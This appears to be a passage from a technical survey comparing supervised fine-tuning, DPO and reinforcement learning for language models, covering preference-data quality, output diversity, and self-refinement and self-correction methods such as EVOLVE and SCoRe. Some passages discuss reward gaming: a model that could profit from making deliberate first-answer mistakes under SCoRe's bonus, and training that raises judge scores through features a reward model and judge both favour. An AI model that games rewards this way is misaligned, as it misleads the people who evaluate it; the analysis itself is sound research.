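| Preference for the stronger teacher | 80.2% | 87.4% |

Imitation works better when the teachers make different mistakes, but contrast works much better when they share mistakes, because most of the error then cancels in the subtraction. Two models from the same family probably share many faults, which would make them a good source of preference pairs. The cancellation that stops DPO from teaching a shared format can therefore also stop it from teaching shared faults.

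Both SFT and preference training must stop early, because the student's score falls if training runs for too many steps. With enough steps, SFT lowers the score to 70%, the same as its teacher's, and preference training that contrasts teachers with unrelated errors lowers it to 57%.

### The quality of the chosen responses

Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, also started from the Tülu-3-8B-SFT model but reached a seemingly opposite conclusion, that the quality of the chosen responses matters most. They used a reward model to rank five responses to each of 41,633 UltraFeedback prompts as best, high, medium, low and worst. They then varied either the chosen or the rejected response while keeping the other fixed. They averaged each score over three runs.

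| Chosen / rejected | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Before DPO | 12.7% | 76.8% |
| Low / worst | 25.8% | 79.3% |
| Medium / worst | 26.7% | 78.6% |
| High / worst | 30.9% | 79.5% |
| Best / worst | 36.5% | 80.4% |
| Best / low | 34.5% | 80.8% |
| Best / medium | 34.2% | 80.2% |
| Best / high | 33.6% | 79.0% |

Improving the chosen response from low to best quality added 10.7 points on AlpacaEval 2, while changing the rejected response moved the score by at most 2.9 points.

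Changing only the chosen or only the rejected responses also changes the reward gap between them, so Pan and colleagues tried to separate the effect of the gap from the effect of the chosen responses' quality. When they raised the average reward of the chosen responses by about 2.2 points and kept the gap almost constant, the win rate rose from 24.3% to 33.0%. When they kept the chosen responses the same and widened the gap by 1.6 reward points, the win rate rose only from 31.6% to 33.0%.

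They also prove that one form of DPO is almost the same as SFT. Suppose the chosen responses are fixed and the model writes a fresh rejected response each time. The gradient of the DPO loss is

−β E[ w · ( ∇log π(y⁺ | x) − ∇log π(y⁻ | x) ) ]

where w is the weight on the pair, which starts at ½. While w stays near ½, the second gradient averages to zero, because raising the probability of every response in proportion to how often the model gives it would make the total exceed 1. In symbols, Σ π ∇log π = Σ ∇π = ∇1 = 0. What remains is the SFT gradient multiplied by β/2. As the model moves and w changes, the next term in the approximation is a KL penalty for leaving the reference model.

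The result depends on using the model's samples without filtering them. If a developer picks the worst of several samples as the rejected response, the gradients from rejected responses no longer average to zero, so these responses affect training.

In Pan and colleagues' experiment, online DPO and SFT on the same chosen responses gave similar scores. They do not compare these results with their earlier DPO run, which used fixed rejected responses, but the comparison is useful because that run used the same chosen responses.

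| Test | Before | SFT on the best responses | Online DPO | DPO, best over worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2 | 12.7 | 35.8 | 37.6 | 36.5 |
| GSM8K | 76.8 | 79.5 | 79.7 | 80.4 |
| TruthfulQA | 46.8 | 57.1 | 58.0 | 62.2 |
| IFEval | 74.3 | 74.1 | 74.5 | 77.4 |
| MMLU | 62.1 | 61.6 | 62.0 | 64.8 |

Training with fixed rejected responses from other sources produced gains that SFT did not, especially on the last three tests. The SFT run used a single learning rate, so better tuning might narrow the difference.

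### Whether the two studies conflict

Most of the apparent conflict comes from where the responses originate. Pan and colleagues show that, if chosen and rejected responses are independent draws from distributions π⁺ and π⁻, the model that minimises the DPO loss is

π(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x) · ( π⁺(y | x) / π⁻(y | x) )^(1/β)

Suppose a model gives good responses 80% of the time, while the chosen responses in its training data are good 60% of the time and the rejected ones 40%. SFT on the chosen responses would lower the model to 60%. In the formula, the odds of a good response are 1.5 among the chosen and 0.67 among the rejected, a ratio of 2.25. At β = 1, DPO multiplies the model's own odds by that ratio, from 4 to 9, which raises the model to 90%, an effect called delta learning. If the rejected responses instead come from the reference model, π_ref and π⁻ cancel, and DPO gives 60%, the same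 as SFT.

Pan and colleagues argue that a model shouldn't become much better than the chosen responses it is trained on. Their formula supports this when the rejected responses come from the model itself, but not when they come from a weaker model.

Their gradient argument also applies in reverse, to the experiment where Llama's own responses were the chosen ones and its sibling's were the rejected ones. Had Llama's responses been random samples from the model, their gradients would have averaged to zero at the start of training, and all of the training signal would have come from the rejected responses. They were instead Llama's single most likely outputs, so the cancellation is not exact, but this explains why Llama had nothing to learn from SFT on them.

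Preference pairs with mediocre chosen responses were useful in both studies. Training Tülu on pairs that ranked "low" responses above "worst" ones doubled its AlpacaEval 2 score.

Pan and colleagues also prove that DPO leaves the probability of a response unchanged if no pair contains it. The proof assumes that each response's probability can be adjusted separately, which is not true of a language model. The model that wrote 81 headings after training only on responses with two or three is an example of the result failing in practice.

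Studies disagree about whether improving chosen responses that are already very good helps further. Geng and colleagues found little further benefit once the chosen responses came from a model as good as the one being trained, while Pan and colleagues found steady gains up to the best tier. Differences in the tests explain some of the disagreement. Replacing low-quality chosen responses with the best ones added about one point on GSM8K and on IFEval, but much more on AlpacaEval 2, where a judge scores style as well as substance. The studies also measured quality differently. One varied the size of the model that wrote the responses, and the other used a reward model to select among responses to the same prompt.

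### Which capabilities need the rejected response

Good examples account for most of the improvement in general conversation. SFT on the best responses gained 23.1 points on AlpacaEval 2, compared with 23.8 for DPO. This holds only if the examples are better than what the model already writes. Training on weak examples lowered the score from 24.9 to 8.9.

The contrast between chosen and rejected responses helps more with following precise instructions. SFT on the best responses did not improve IFEval scores, while DPO on the same responses added 3.1 points. One likely reason is that comparing a good answer with one that breaks the instruction shows which features satisfy the instruction, which is unclear from the good answer alone. Truthfulness benefits from both methods, with SFT accounting for about two thirds of the gain on TruthfulQA.

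SFT on weak responses cut Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's MMLU score from 71.8 to 65.7, while DPO left it nearly unchanged at 72.0. Neither method is likely to have taught the model many new facts, so the difference probably reflects how much existing knowledge each one preserved. DPO may disturb less of that knowledge because its updates depend on how two responses differ.

In mathematics, how much preference training improves on SFT depends on what distinguishes the preferred responses from the rejected ones. In the Tülu experiment, the reward model ranked responses by overall quality, and DPO beat SFT by only 0.9 points on GSM8K. Pang and colleagues paired correct solutions with incorrect ones from the same model, and training on these pairs beat SFT by 7.9 points once the loss also kept the probability of the correct solutions high.

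### Generalisation to new kinds of input

Supervised and preference-trained models may differ on unfamiliar prompts in ways that scores on familiar prompts don't show. The standard early study is *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues, 2023). They trained LLaMA-7B to summarise Reddit posts, then tested it on both Reddit posts and news articles. GPT-4 preferred the RLHF model's summaries to the SFT model's on both, but the two models' performance dropped by about the same amount from Reddit to news.

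For instruction following, they tested existing models on new instructions of increasing difficulty. The SFT and RLHF models again lost similar amounts of performance on general requests, but the RLHF model lost much less on instructions with several dependent steps.

In these experiments, the RLHF model started as the SFT model and was then trained further on tens of thousands of human comparisons, so the two models were not trained on the same data. The results show that an extra preference stage can help on unfamiliar inputs, but not that preference training generalises better than the same amount of extra SFT would.

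*An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) repeated the Reddit-to-news test with newer models and five preference methods. For Llama-3.1-8B, SFT on Reddit summaries alone gave a 36.1% win rate against the reference summaries for news, and adding news summaries to the SFT data raised it to 57.3%. SFT alone on news summaries written by a larger model gave the best result, 83.4%. Preference methods that used those same summaries as chosen responses did not beat it, so summarisation seems to be another skill for which good examples can be enough.

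Research on reinforcement learning more broadly has also weakened the idea that SFT only memorises. *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* (2025) attributes much of the apparent memorisation to training on prompts with fixed wording. SFT matched or beat reinforcement learning on the paper's decision-making tests when the training data included varied prompts and worked reasoning. *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"* (2026) proves, in a simplified model, that SFT generalises to new problems when its data cover the methods needed to solve them. Reinforcement learning spreads probability more evenly across possible answers, which helps when the data favour one method. Neither result is directly about preference pairs.

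### Diversity of output

Kirk and colleagues also sampled 16 summaries of each of 500 posts and measured how much they differed. The RLHF model's summaries were much more alike than the SFT model's in both wording and meaning, although they contradicted one another about as often. A stronger KL penalty, which should keep the model closer to its more varied SFT version, reduced diversity further and made the summaries worse.

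That study compared RLHF only with SFT, so it could not show how much of the base model's diversity SFT had already removed. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) measured this in Olmo 3, an open model family with public checkpoints from every stage. The Think version learned long chains of reasoning from two teacher models, and the Instruct version learned from a broader mix of data. The table gives the change in diversity of meaning at each stage, as a percentage of the base model's diversity, averaged over 15 tasks.

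| Version | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Diversity left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |

SFT removed more diversity than DPO in both versions, but DPO removed far more from Instruct than from Think, and Instruct had more diversity left after SFT. The data therefore seem to matter at least as much as the method. The comparison is imperfect because Instruct's SFT stage started from Think's SFT model and recovered some of the diversity that model had lost. Versions trained by reinforcement learning straight from the base model kept 93% of its diversity, but their stories were no better than the base model's.

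Longer SFT on the same data can also narrow a model's output. In *When RL Fails after SFT* (2026), token entropy fell from 0.184 to 0.024 when SFT continued until the training loss was almost zero. Token entropy measures how evenly the model spreads probability over possible next tokens. Accuracy on the first attempt at MATH-500 problems rose only from 15.2% to 15.8%, while the added gain from several attempts fell from 15.3 points to 11.2.

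A model that stops making mistakes also gives fewer different answers, so some loss of diversity is harmless. Karouzos and colleagues separated this effect from a loss of variety in correct answers by measuring diversity among correct answers only. On IFEval, 83% of the drop in diversity remained, so the model had fewer ways of answering correctly. On MBPP, a set of short Python programming tasks, only 38% remained, so most of the lost variety had been wrong code.

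## Self-refinement: an experiment that alters each stage in turn

Most of the comparisons so far score a model's direct response, its first answer to a prompt. Self-refinement is a separate skill: the model sees the prompt and its own earlier response, and must improve on that response without outside feedback. Ordinary SFT and DPO contain no examples of this task, so any ability to do it must come from pretraining or carry over from answering prompts directly.

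In *Evolving LLMs' Self-Refinement Capability via Iterative Preference Optimization*, Zeng, Cui and colleagues (2025) added refinement to both stages. They call their method EVOLVE, but called it ARIES in the first version of the paper. The results below come from the fourth version (October 2025) and are for the base model Llama-3.1-8B unless another model is named.

After ordinary SFT, refining did not help on AlpacaEval 2. The length-controlled win rate was 15.9% for direct responses and 13.8% after three refinements. With 805 prompts, a win rate in this range has a standard error of a little over one point, so the drop is weak evidence that refining does harm, but better evidence that it doesn't bring a large improvement by default.

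*RefineBench* tests refinement on 1,000 hard problems from 11 domains, using a checklist for each problem. Even frontier models struggled to fix their own incorrect responses unaided, but they did well with targeted feedback. Their main difficulty therefore seems to be finding what is wrong.

### Refinement in the supervised stage

The modified SFT stage uses preference pairs instead of single example responses. For each pair, the loss is

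L = −log π(y⁺ | x) − log π(y⁺ | x, y⁻, z)

The first term is ordinary SFT on the chosen response. The second term trains the model to write the same response when the input also includes the rejected response y⁻ and a fixed instruction z to write a better answer. With the Moon-landing pair from earlier, the input would be the request, the answer about the lunar module's descent and the instruction z, and the target would be the answer about astronauts bouncing as they walked.

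Language models tend to repeat text in their context, which is a problem when that text is a weak draft. The second term discourages this, because any probability the model assigns to copying the draft is unavailable for the chosen response.

The term has two limitations as training for revision. The chosen response is normally a separate answer to the prompt, not an edited version of the rejected one, so the model is trained to replace drafts rather than repair them. The drafts may also come from other models, whereas at test time the model has to improve its own.

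The added term did not change the score for direct responses on AlpacaEval 2, which was 15.9% with either kind of SFT. After three refinements, however, the model with modified SFT scored 20.0%, 6.2 points higher than the model with ordinary SFT. Since the two models' first answers scored the same, the difference comes from how well they refined them.

### Refinement in the preference stage

DPO compares two responses to a prompt, whereas a preference loss for refining compares the model improving a draft with the model repeating it.

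Such a loss can be derived in much the same way as DPO. Let y be the draft and y′ the revision. The aim is to make the revision likely to beat the draft while staying close to the reference model, so training should maximise

E[ P(y′ ≻ y | x) ] − β · KL( π(· | x, y, z) ‖ π_ref(· | x, y, z) )

where P(y′ ≻ y | x) is the probability that people prefer the revision. This is the RLHF objective with that probability as the reward, so the earlier formula for the best model applies, with P in place of r.

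One of the possible revisions is the draft itself, unchanged. A response compared with itself wins half the time, so its reward is ½. Solving the formula for the reward, as in DPO, and subtracting the draft's reward from the revision's gives

P(y′ ≻ y | x) − ½ = β log[ π(y′ | x, y, z) / π_ref(y′ | x, y, z) ] − β log[ π(y | x, y, z) / π_ref(y | x, y, z) ]

Suppose the draft is the rejected response, the revision is the chosen one, and the revision would always win. The left side is then ½. Training can minimize the squared difference between the two sides. At β = 0.1, this loss reaches zero when the log odds of writing the revision instead of repeating the draft have risen by 5, which multiplies the odds by about 148. A logistic loss like DPO's would keep falling as the log odds rose further.

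Both versions directly lower the probability of repeating the draft, which the SFT term does only indirectly. Like DPO, they can also cause likelihood displacement.

Zeng and colleagues combine their refining loss with ordinary DPO, using a weight, α, to set the balance. The DPO part matters because the refining loss always includes a draft in the model's input, so it could change direct responses only through the parameters that the two tasks share. A better direct response is useful in itself and also gives the model a better draft to refine.

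### Training rounds on the model's own refinements

After the modified SFT and the first round of preference training, the model produces its own data by answering prompts and refining the answers. A reward model scores the results, and the scores determine which responses go into the preference data for the next round. Two further such rounds produce the final model.

These are the length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2:

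| Training | Direct response | After three refinements | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SFT | 15.9% | 13.8% | −2.1 |
| Ordinary SFT, then DPO | 17.9% | 18.3% | +0.4 |
| Modified SFT | 15.9% | 20.0% | +4.1 |
| Modified SFT, then modified preference training | 19.1% | 28.8% | +9.7 |
| The same, after two further rounds | 45.0% | 62.3% | +17.3 |

Ordinary DPO slightly improved the model's direct responses but left it unable to gain from refining them. The modified preference stage improved direct responses by a similar amount and more than doubled the gain from refining.

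The win rate of refined responses rose from 13.8% to 62.3%, with more than two thirds of the rise coming in the last two rounds. Those rounds added 33.5 points, of which 25.9 came from better direct responses and 7.6 from a larger gain from refining. The final model's high score is therefore mostly the result of better direct responses, although refining also became more effective, even allowing for the higher starting point. Refining multiplied the odds of winning by 1.3 after modified SFT, 1.7 after the first preference round and 2.0 at the end.

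The last two rounds also trained the model for longer and used its own responses, selected by a reward model. Fresh samples help ordinary DPO too, so we can't credit the refining losses with the whole increase from 28.8% to 62.3%.

### Are the two stages complementary?

Zeng and colleagues also compared combinations of ordinary and modified stages in an ablation, and concluded that the two modifications are "truly complementary". That could mean only that each modification adds something, or that the two interact. The benchmark scores can't establish an interaction, because they cover only two of the four combinations. The scores here are for refined responses:

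| | Ordinary DPO | DPO with the refining loss |
|---|---|---|
| **Ordinary SFT** | 18.3% | no benchmark score |
| **Modified SFT** | no benchmark score | 28.8% |

The two modifications together raise the score by 10.5 points, but separating their effects requires two missing scores, one for modified SFT followed by ordinary DPO and one for ordinary SFT followed by the refining loss. If either combination scored 28%, its single modification would account for nearly all of the gain. The modifications reinforce each other only if the two missing scores add up to less than 47.1, the sum of the two known ones.

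The closest benchmarked case to the top-right cell is SRPO, an earlier preference method that also trains a model to improve on a given response. Its training objective is different, so its score can't directly replace the missing one.

The scores for SFT alone allow a rougher check. Modified SFT beat ordinary SFT by 6.2 points on refined responses, and DPO added 4.5 points to ordinary SFT. If these gains added up, modified SFT followed by DPO would reach 24.5%. The fully modified pipeline scored 4.3 points higher.

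This surplus is weak evidence of an interaction. It combines four scores, each with sampling error, and its standard error is nearly 3 points if those errors are independent. On the odds scale, the surplus shrinks to about 2.9 points. The refining loss could also be better than plain DPO after any kind of SFT, which would produce the same surplus even if neither stage made the other more effective.

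There is good evidence that each modification helps. Modified SFT clearly improved refined responses, and the modified preference stage then added 8.8 points, well beyond sampling error. For conversation, then, preference training can still add a lot after a supervised stage that teaches refinement.

### The opposite pattern in mathematics

Preference training improved first answers on MATH but made refined answers worse.

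| Training | Direct accuracy | Refined accuracy | Gain from refining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modified SFT | 32.8% | 45.5% | 12.7 |
| Modified SFT, then modified preference training | 38.3% | 42.4% | 4.1 |

A developer who wanted the best refined answers to these problems would have done better to stop after SFT. Refining removed a net 19% of the errors after SFT but only 7% after preference training, so having fewer mistakes left to fix doesn't fully explain the smaller gain.

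Refining may have helped less partly because preference training taught the model to make some of the same improvements in its first answer. For example, if a model used to leave out steps in its first attempt and include them in its second, a preference for complete solutions could teach it to include them in the first. Direct accuracy would rise, and refining would have less left to improve. That would explain the smaller gain, but not why refined accuracy fell.

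The fall suggests that the model also became worse at revising solutions. Preference training may have concentrated probability on fewer answers, as it often does, making a second attempt more likely to repeat the first mistake. Alternatively, the preferences may have rewarded the wrong kind of revision. Zeng and colleagues use mathematics to test whether refinement carries over to tasks outside the training data. A model that has learned to make answers more complete or better organised may do the same to a wrong solution without finding the error.

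Refining also raised accuracy on MATH by 11.3 points after ordinary SFT, which doesn't train the model to refine. The gain after modified SFT was 12.7 points, so teaching refinement in the supervised stage added only 1.4 points, compared with 6.2 on AlpacaEval 2.

The paper's sixth version, retitled *Evolving LLMs' Self-Refinement Capability via Synergistic Training-Inference Optimization*, makes the general claim that language models show "no clear evidence of inherent Self-Refinement". That claim fits the chat results for ordinary SFT but is hard to reconcile with the result above.

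A model's MATH score can rise on a second attempt even if the model did not find its own errors, because the attempt also gives it another chance to finish its working or to put the answer in the format the scorer requires. Counting the wrong answers that became right, and how many of those had only a formatting fault, would distinguish these explanations.

### The draft or the instruction

In *Improving Preference Alignment of LLM with Inference-Free Self-Refinement*, Ma, Tian and colleagues found that a fixed instruction to improve an answer can by itself lead a model to write responses that people would prefer, even without specific feedback or an initial response. They describe the instruction as a constraint on the model's output distribution.

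EVOLVE's training could easily strengthen this effect. In the second SFT term, the refining instruction always comes before a chosen response, so the model can lower its loss by learning to give its best answer whenever it sees the instruction, without comparing anything with the draft. The refining preference loss does use the draft, but the model can lower that loss by not repeating the draft, without identifying what is wrong with it.

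An experiment could separate the two effects by keeping the instruction and either removing the draft or replacing it with one for an unrelated prompt. If the scores stayed the same, the model would have learned to answer better on request rather than to refine a draft. That would still be useful, and it would take less compute, since the model could skip the draft and give the better answer directly.

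### What the final score measures

With three refinements, the final model produces four responses for every prompt. Zeng and colleagues report that it surpasses GPT-4o on AlpacaEval 2, based on a score of 62.3% for its refined responses. Its direct responses score 45.0%. The comparison therefore shows what an 8-billion-parameter model can do with extra computation at the time of use, but doesn't show that its first answers are as good as GPT-4o's.

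Response length explains little of the final score, because the raw win rate was 63.3%, only one point above the length-controlled figure. The refined responses also scored 50.3% on Arena-Hard, about level with that test's baseline model. But length control does not remove a judge's preference for a certain tone or layout, and each round of refinement gives a model another chance to add features that judges like.

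The same concern applies to the training data. The model refines responses for users without feedback, but a reward model guided its last two rounds of training. If that reward model and the AlpacaEval judge both favor certain features, training will raise the score whether or not those features make the answers more useful. Zeng and colleagues also tried a different reward model, which is a good test of whether the method depends on one particular reward model but can't detect a bias that reward models and judges share.

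MATH is less exposed to this problem because it needs no judge model, so its results are more worrying for the method. The preference stage increased the gain from refining where a model judged the responses but reduced it where the answers could be checked.

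## Self-correction taught by demonstrations, preferences or reinforcement learning

EVOLVE started refinement with SFT and strengthened it with preference training, but the pattern broke down in mathematics, where a revision can turn a right answer into a wrong one. Let p be the share of first answers that are right, f the chance that a second attempt fixes a wrong answer, and b the chance that it breaks a right one. A second attempt then changes accuracy by

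(1 − p) · f − p · b

Without special training, a model's accuracy can fall substantially when it is asked to correct its own answers. In *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*, Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) told Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash that its solutions to MATH problems might contain an error and asked it to correct any it found. Accuracy fell from 52.6% to 41.4%.

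### Why imitating corrections falls short

Kumar and colleagues first tried SFT on two kinds of correction examples. STaR examples are the model's own successful corrections of wrong answers. Pair-SFT examples combine a wrong answer with a separately sampled right answer to the same problem. The researchers also tried adding examples in which both answers were right. "Fixed" and "broken" are shares of all problems.

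| SFT data | First answer | Second answer | Fixed | Broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.6% | 41.4% | 4.6% | 15.8% |
| STaR | 55.4% | 41.2% | 5.4% | 19.6% |
| STaR, with right-to-right examples | 53.6% | 54.0% | 2.6% | 2.2% |
| Pair-SFT | 52.4% | 54.2% | 5.4% | 3.6% |
| Pair-SFT, with right-to-right examples | 55.0% | 55.0% | 0% | 0% |

In the original STaR data the first answer is always wrong, so the model has no examples of leaving a right answer alone. Adding such examples prevented most of the damage but also most of the corrections. The model in the last row never turned a wrong answer into a right one, or the reverse. Kumar and colleagues call this "behaviour collapse". They measured how much the second answers differed from the first and found that the fine-tuned models often made no edits. A model that copies its draft has f = b = 0, so its accuracy doesn't change, which is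 still better than losing 11.2 points.

The other failure is a mismatch between the mistakes in the training data and those the model makes later. During Pair-SFT, Kumar and colleagues tested the model on first answers from the original model and on its own new first answers. It got better at correcting the original model's answers and worse at correcting its own. On code, Pair-SFT similarly raised Gemini 1.0 Pro's success at repairing another model's programs from 47.3% to 59.8%, but accuracy fell by 1.8 points when the model revised its own programs.

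### Reinforcement learning in two phases

Training on fresh samples removes the mismatch, but it doesn't prevent collapse. When Kumar and colleagues used ordinary reinforcement learning to reward the second answer, both answers improved, but the gap between them didn't widen. On the training problems, a model earns the same reward whether it gets the answer right the first time and repeats it or makes a mistake and then fixes it.

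Their method, SCoRe, makes the copying strategy less attractive. The first phase maximises

E[ r(y₂) − β₂ · KL( π(· | x) ‖ π_ref(· | x) ) ]

where y₂ is the second answer and r is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The strong KL penalty applies only to the first answer. First answers therefore stay about as flawed as before, and the model can earn more only by revising them better.

The second phase rewards both answers and adds a bonus of α · ( r(y₂) − r(y₁) ), with α ideally above 1. These are the total rewards if α is 2, leaving out the KL penalty:

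| First answer, then second | Without the bonus | With the bonus |
|---|---|---|
| Right, right | 2 | 2 |
| Wrong, right | 1 | 3 |
| Right, wrong | 1 | −1 |
| Wrong, wrong | 0 | 0 |

On these totals, a deliberate mistake followed by a correction scores higher than two right answers. There is no sign that the model learned to make mistakes on purpose, since its first answers were right 60.0% of the time with or without the bonus.

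After both phases, accuracy on MATH rose from 60.0% on the first answer to 64.4% on the second. Kumar and colleagues describe this as a 15.6-point improvement in self-correction, because revising had previously lowered accuracy by 11.2 points and now raised it by 4.4. Nearly all of the improvement came from changing fewer right answers to wrong ones. The share of problems where this happened fell from 15.8% to 1.4%, while the share where a wrong answer was corrected rose only from 4.6% to 5.8%. On HumanEval, a programming test, the share corrected rose more, from 7.9% to 15.2%, and the gain from revising rose from 3.0 points to 12.2.

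SCoRe's MATH model corrected 14.5% of its wrong first answers and changed 2.3% of its right ones to wrong ones. At the same rates, a model with 90% first-answer accuracy would lose about 0.65 percentage points by revising. As first-answer accuracy rises, self-correction depends more on leaving right answers unchanged.

The ablations removed one part of SCoRe at a time:

| Training | First answer | Second answer | Gain |
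|---|---|---|---|
| Full SCoRe | 60.0% | 64.4% | +4.4 |
| No first phase | 59.2% | 61.4% | +2.2 |
| No bonus | 60.0% | 62.6% | +2.6 |
| STaR in place of reinforcement learning in the second phase | 56.2% | 58.4% | +2.2 |
| Reinforcement learning on single answers only | 61.8% | 59.4% | −2.4 |

The middle three gains are each about two points below the full method's, or roughly ten of the 500 test problems, which is too small a difference to rank the parts by importance. The last row is more informative because ordinary reinforcement learning produced the best first answers, but the model did worse when it revised them.

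SCoRe keeps a preparatory stage but uses reinforcement learning for it instead of SFT. Kumar and colleagues ruled out SFT because it had collapsed when used alone. Their main ablations don't test whether SFT would have worked as preparation for the second stage.

### Supervised examples as a starting point

Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *S²R*, did start with SFT. Their examples contain up to four attempts at a problem, with a check after each one, and harder problems get more attempts. The wrong attempts come from the model being trained, which reduces the mismatch. The loss skips those attempts and covers only the checks and the final correct solution, so the model doesn't learn to imitate its mistakes. Reinforcement learning then rewards a correct final answer. These are the scores on MATH-500:

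| Model | Before | After SFT | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 51.0% | 81.6% | 84.4% |
| Qwen2-7B-Instruct | 51.2% | 61.2% | 64.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 48.0% | 49.6% | 55.0% |

SFT accounts for 92% of the total gain on the first model and 23% on the last, so its share depends heavily on the starting model. The 30-point jump is also a poor measure of self-correction, because SFT on the same number of long solutions from another model brought Qwen2.5-Math-7B to 80.2%. Qwen2.5-Math-7B could also answer many truncated MATH-500 problems, probably from memory.

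The revisions themselves are better evidence that the later stage strengthens self-correction. After reinforcement learning, the Qwen2.5-Math-7B version fixed more of its wrong answers and changed fewer right answers to wrong ones than it had after SFT. Its average on seven benchmarks rose from 59.3% after SFT to 62.4% after reinforcement learning with fresh samples. The best version that used a fixed set of responses reached 61.6%, so much of the gain didn't require constant fresh sampling. The main comparison has no run without SFT, so it doesn't show whether SFT was necessary.

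A small supervised stage may be enough when the model already has the knowledge to correct an error but doesn't use it. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, planted identical errors in a user's message and in the model's own response. One model corrected a user who gave "The answer is 3" for 1 + 1, but wrote nothing more when the same statement was its own reply. Tsui measures this "blind spot" as the relative drop in accuracy when the error is in the model's response. The drop averaged 64.5% across 14 models.

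Ordinary SFT data rarely demonstrate corrections. Tsui counted words such as "Wait" and "However" and found a median of zero per example in these datasets, compared with 30 and 170 in two large collections of reasoning traces. SFT on 5,306 correction traces reduced the blind spot by 76%. Adding "Wait" after the error reduced it by 89% without any training, so the SFT probably did more to trigger an existing ability than to teach a new one.

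Tests with planted errors overstate that ability, though. When Tsui presented models' naturally occurring errors as a user's, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. Prompting a model to look for errors doesn't help much if it can't recognise the ones it makes.

### Learning to verify before learning to correct

*ReVISE* (Lee, Oh and colleagues, 2025) trained error recognition separately, using preference pairs instead of reinforcement learning. The model samples an answer, then produces a marker that either ends the response or starts a revision. In the first stage, the preferred marker ends the response if the answer is right and starts a revision if it is wrong. DPO is weak at teaching features that both responses in a pair share, but that is an advantage here because both contain the same answer and the model only has to learn the decision.

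The second stage adds the correction. After a wrong answer, the chosen continuation is now the revision marker followed by the reference solution, and the rejected continuation ends the response. Both stages add an SFT term to the DPO loss.

Llama-3.2-1B reached 28.1% on GSM8K this way, compared with 22.1% after ordinary SFT and 26.2% when the SFT data also included the model's own correct solutions. Training on verification and correction together gave 22.6%, so nearly all of the advantage over ordinary SFT depended on teaching them in sequence. Removing the DPO loss lowered the score by 10.3 points, which would leave the model below ordinary SFT, so imitation alone evidently didn't teach it when to revise.

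Lee and colleagues ran no matching ablation that removed the SFT term, and they gave the base model ordinary SFT before either stage. ReVISE therefore shows that preference training mattered, but not whether it could have worked without SFT.

Lee and colleagues did include a control that EVOLVE lacked. When the model chose to revise, they compared its revision with a new answer written without the draft. The revision was more accurate, which suggests that the draft was useful. But they sampled the new answers with some randomness and took the most likely token at each step of the revisions, which may explain part of the difference.

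### Refinement without a supervised stage

ProActive Self-Refinement (PASR) lets a model revise its reasoning before it has finished an answer. *A Stitch in Time Saves Nine* (Han, Wang and colleagues, 2025) trains this behaviour with GRPO, without adding an SFT stage first. A system prompt describes where refinements may go, and the reward has three parts. The first scores whether the output follows that layout, the second scores the quality of the answer, and the third compares that quality with the average for several answers written without refinement. This third part adds 1 if the refined answer is clearly better, subtracts 1 if it is clearly worse, and subtracts 0.5 if there is little difference.

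The table gives average scores on ten benchmarks. The SFT examples were good refinements collected during the reinforcement-learning run.

| Model | Untrained | Prompt only | SFT | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 55.9 | 40.2 | 57.0 | 61.7 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 66.8 | 60.3 | 62.7 | 71.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 60.9 | 51.4 | 52.6 | 69.1 |

Han and colleagues conclude that SFT can't effectively teach this kind of refinement, but their scores suggest that SFT damaged the model more generally. On Qwen3-8B, which had already had extensive post-training, SFT cut accuracy from 72% to 36% on MMLU and from 66.3% to 29.3% on a test of common sense. The SFT runs also used ten times the learning rate of the reinforcement-learning runs. No run put SFT before reinforcement learning, so PASR shows that a model can improve without a separate supervised stage but doesn't show whether adding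 one would help.

The design of the reward strongly affected the results. When Han and colleagues rewarded every refinement, whether or not it helped, Qwen2.5-7B's average score fell from 61.7 to 56.2, close to its score before training. When they compared each refinement with one unrefined answer instead of several, the average was 57.2.

### Reasoning models that check themselves

Reasoning models often write "wait" and reconsider, which looks like self-correction. In *First Try Matters*, Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) located each point where eight such models reached a possible answer to a mathematics problem. More than 90% of the later reflections left the answer unchanged, and usually under 2% changed a wrong answer to a right one. Reflection used between 17% and 48% of the tokens and raised accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 points. These figures leave out corrections made before the first complete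 answer, so they understate the total value of checking.

They also used SFT to test what reflection teaches. They built datasets by cutting reasoning traces after the first candidate answer, the second, and so on up to the sixth, and gave every dataset the same number of tokens. Training on the data with the most reflection produced accuracy 4.05 points higher than training on the data with the least. Better first answers accounted for 3.75 points of this gain and later corrections for 0.3. Traces with more self-checking therefore helped the model solve problems on its first attempt, but taught it almost no additional correction.

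That result matters for methods that rely on SFT alone, such as *Dual-Phase LLM Reasoning* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2026). In its first phase, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct writes two answers to each problem and connects them with text that evaluates the first. The training data balances right and wrong first answers so that the model won't learn to make mistakes on purpose, and the loss excludes the first answers. The second phase samples more solutions to problems the model has failed, up to 100 per problem in the paper's example, and retrains the original model on both sets of data.

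| Training | AIME 2024 | GSM8K | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.7% | 91.7% | 74.2% |
| First phase | 16.7% | 90.6% | 75.4% |
| Both phases | 13.3% | 91.1% | 76.0% |
| SFT on a stronger model's reasoning | 26.7% | 93.0% | 84.2% |

AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so the largest gain amounts to three problems. On these tests, Liu and colleagues' models score well below models trained on a stronger model's reasoning, although Liu and colleagues say the two match. They also don't measure corrections separately, and responses became several times longer, so the improvement may come from more careful first attempts, as in Kang and colleagues' experiment.

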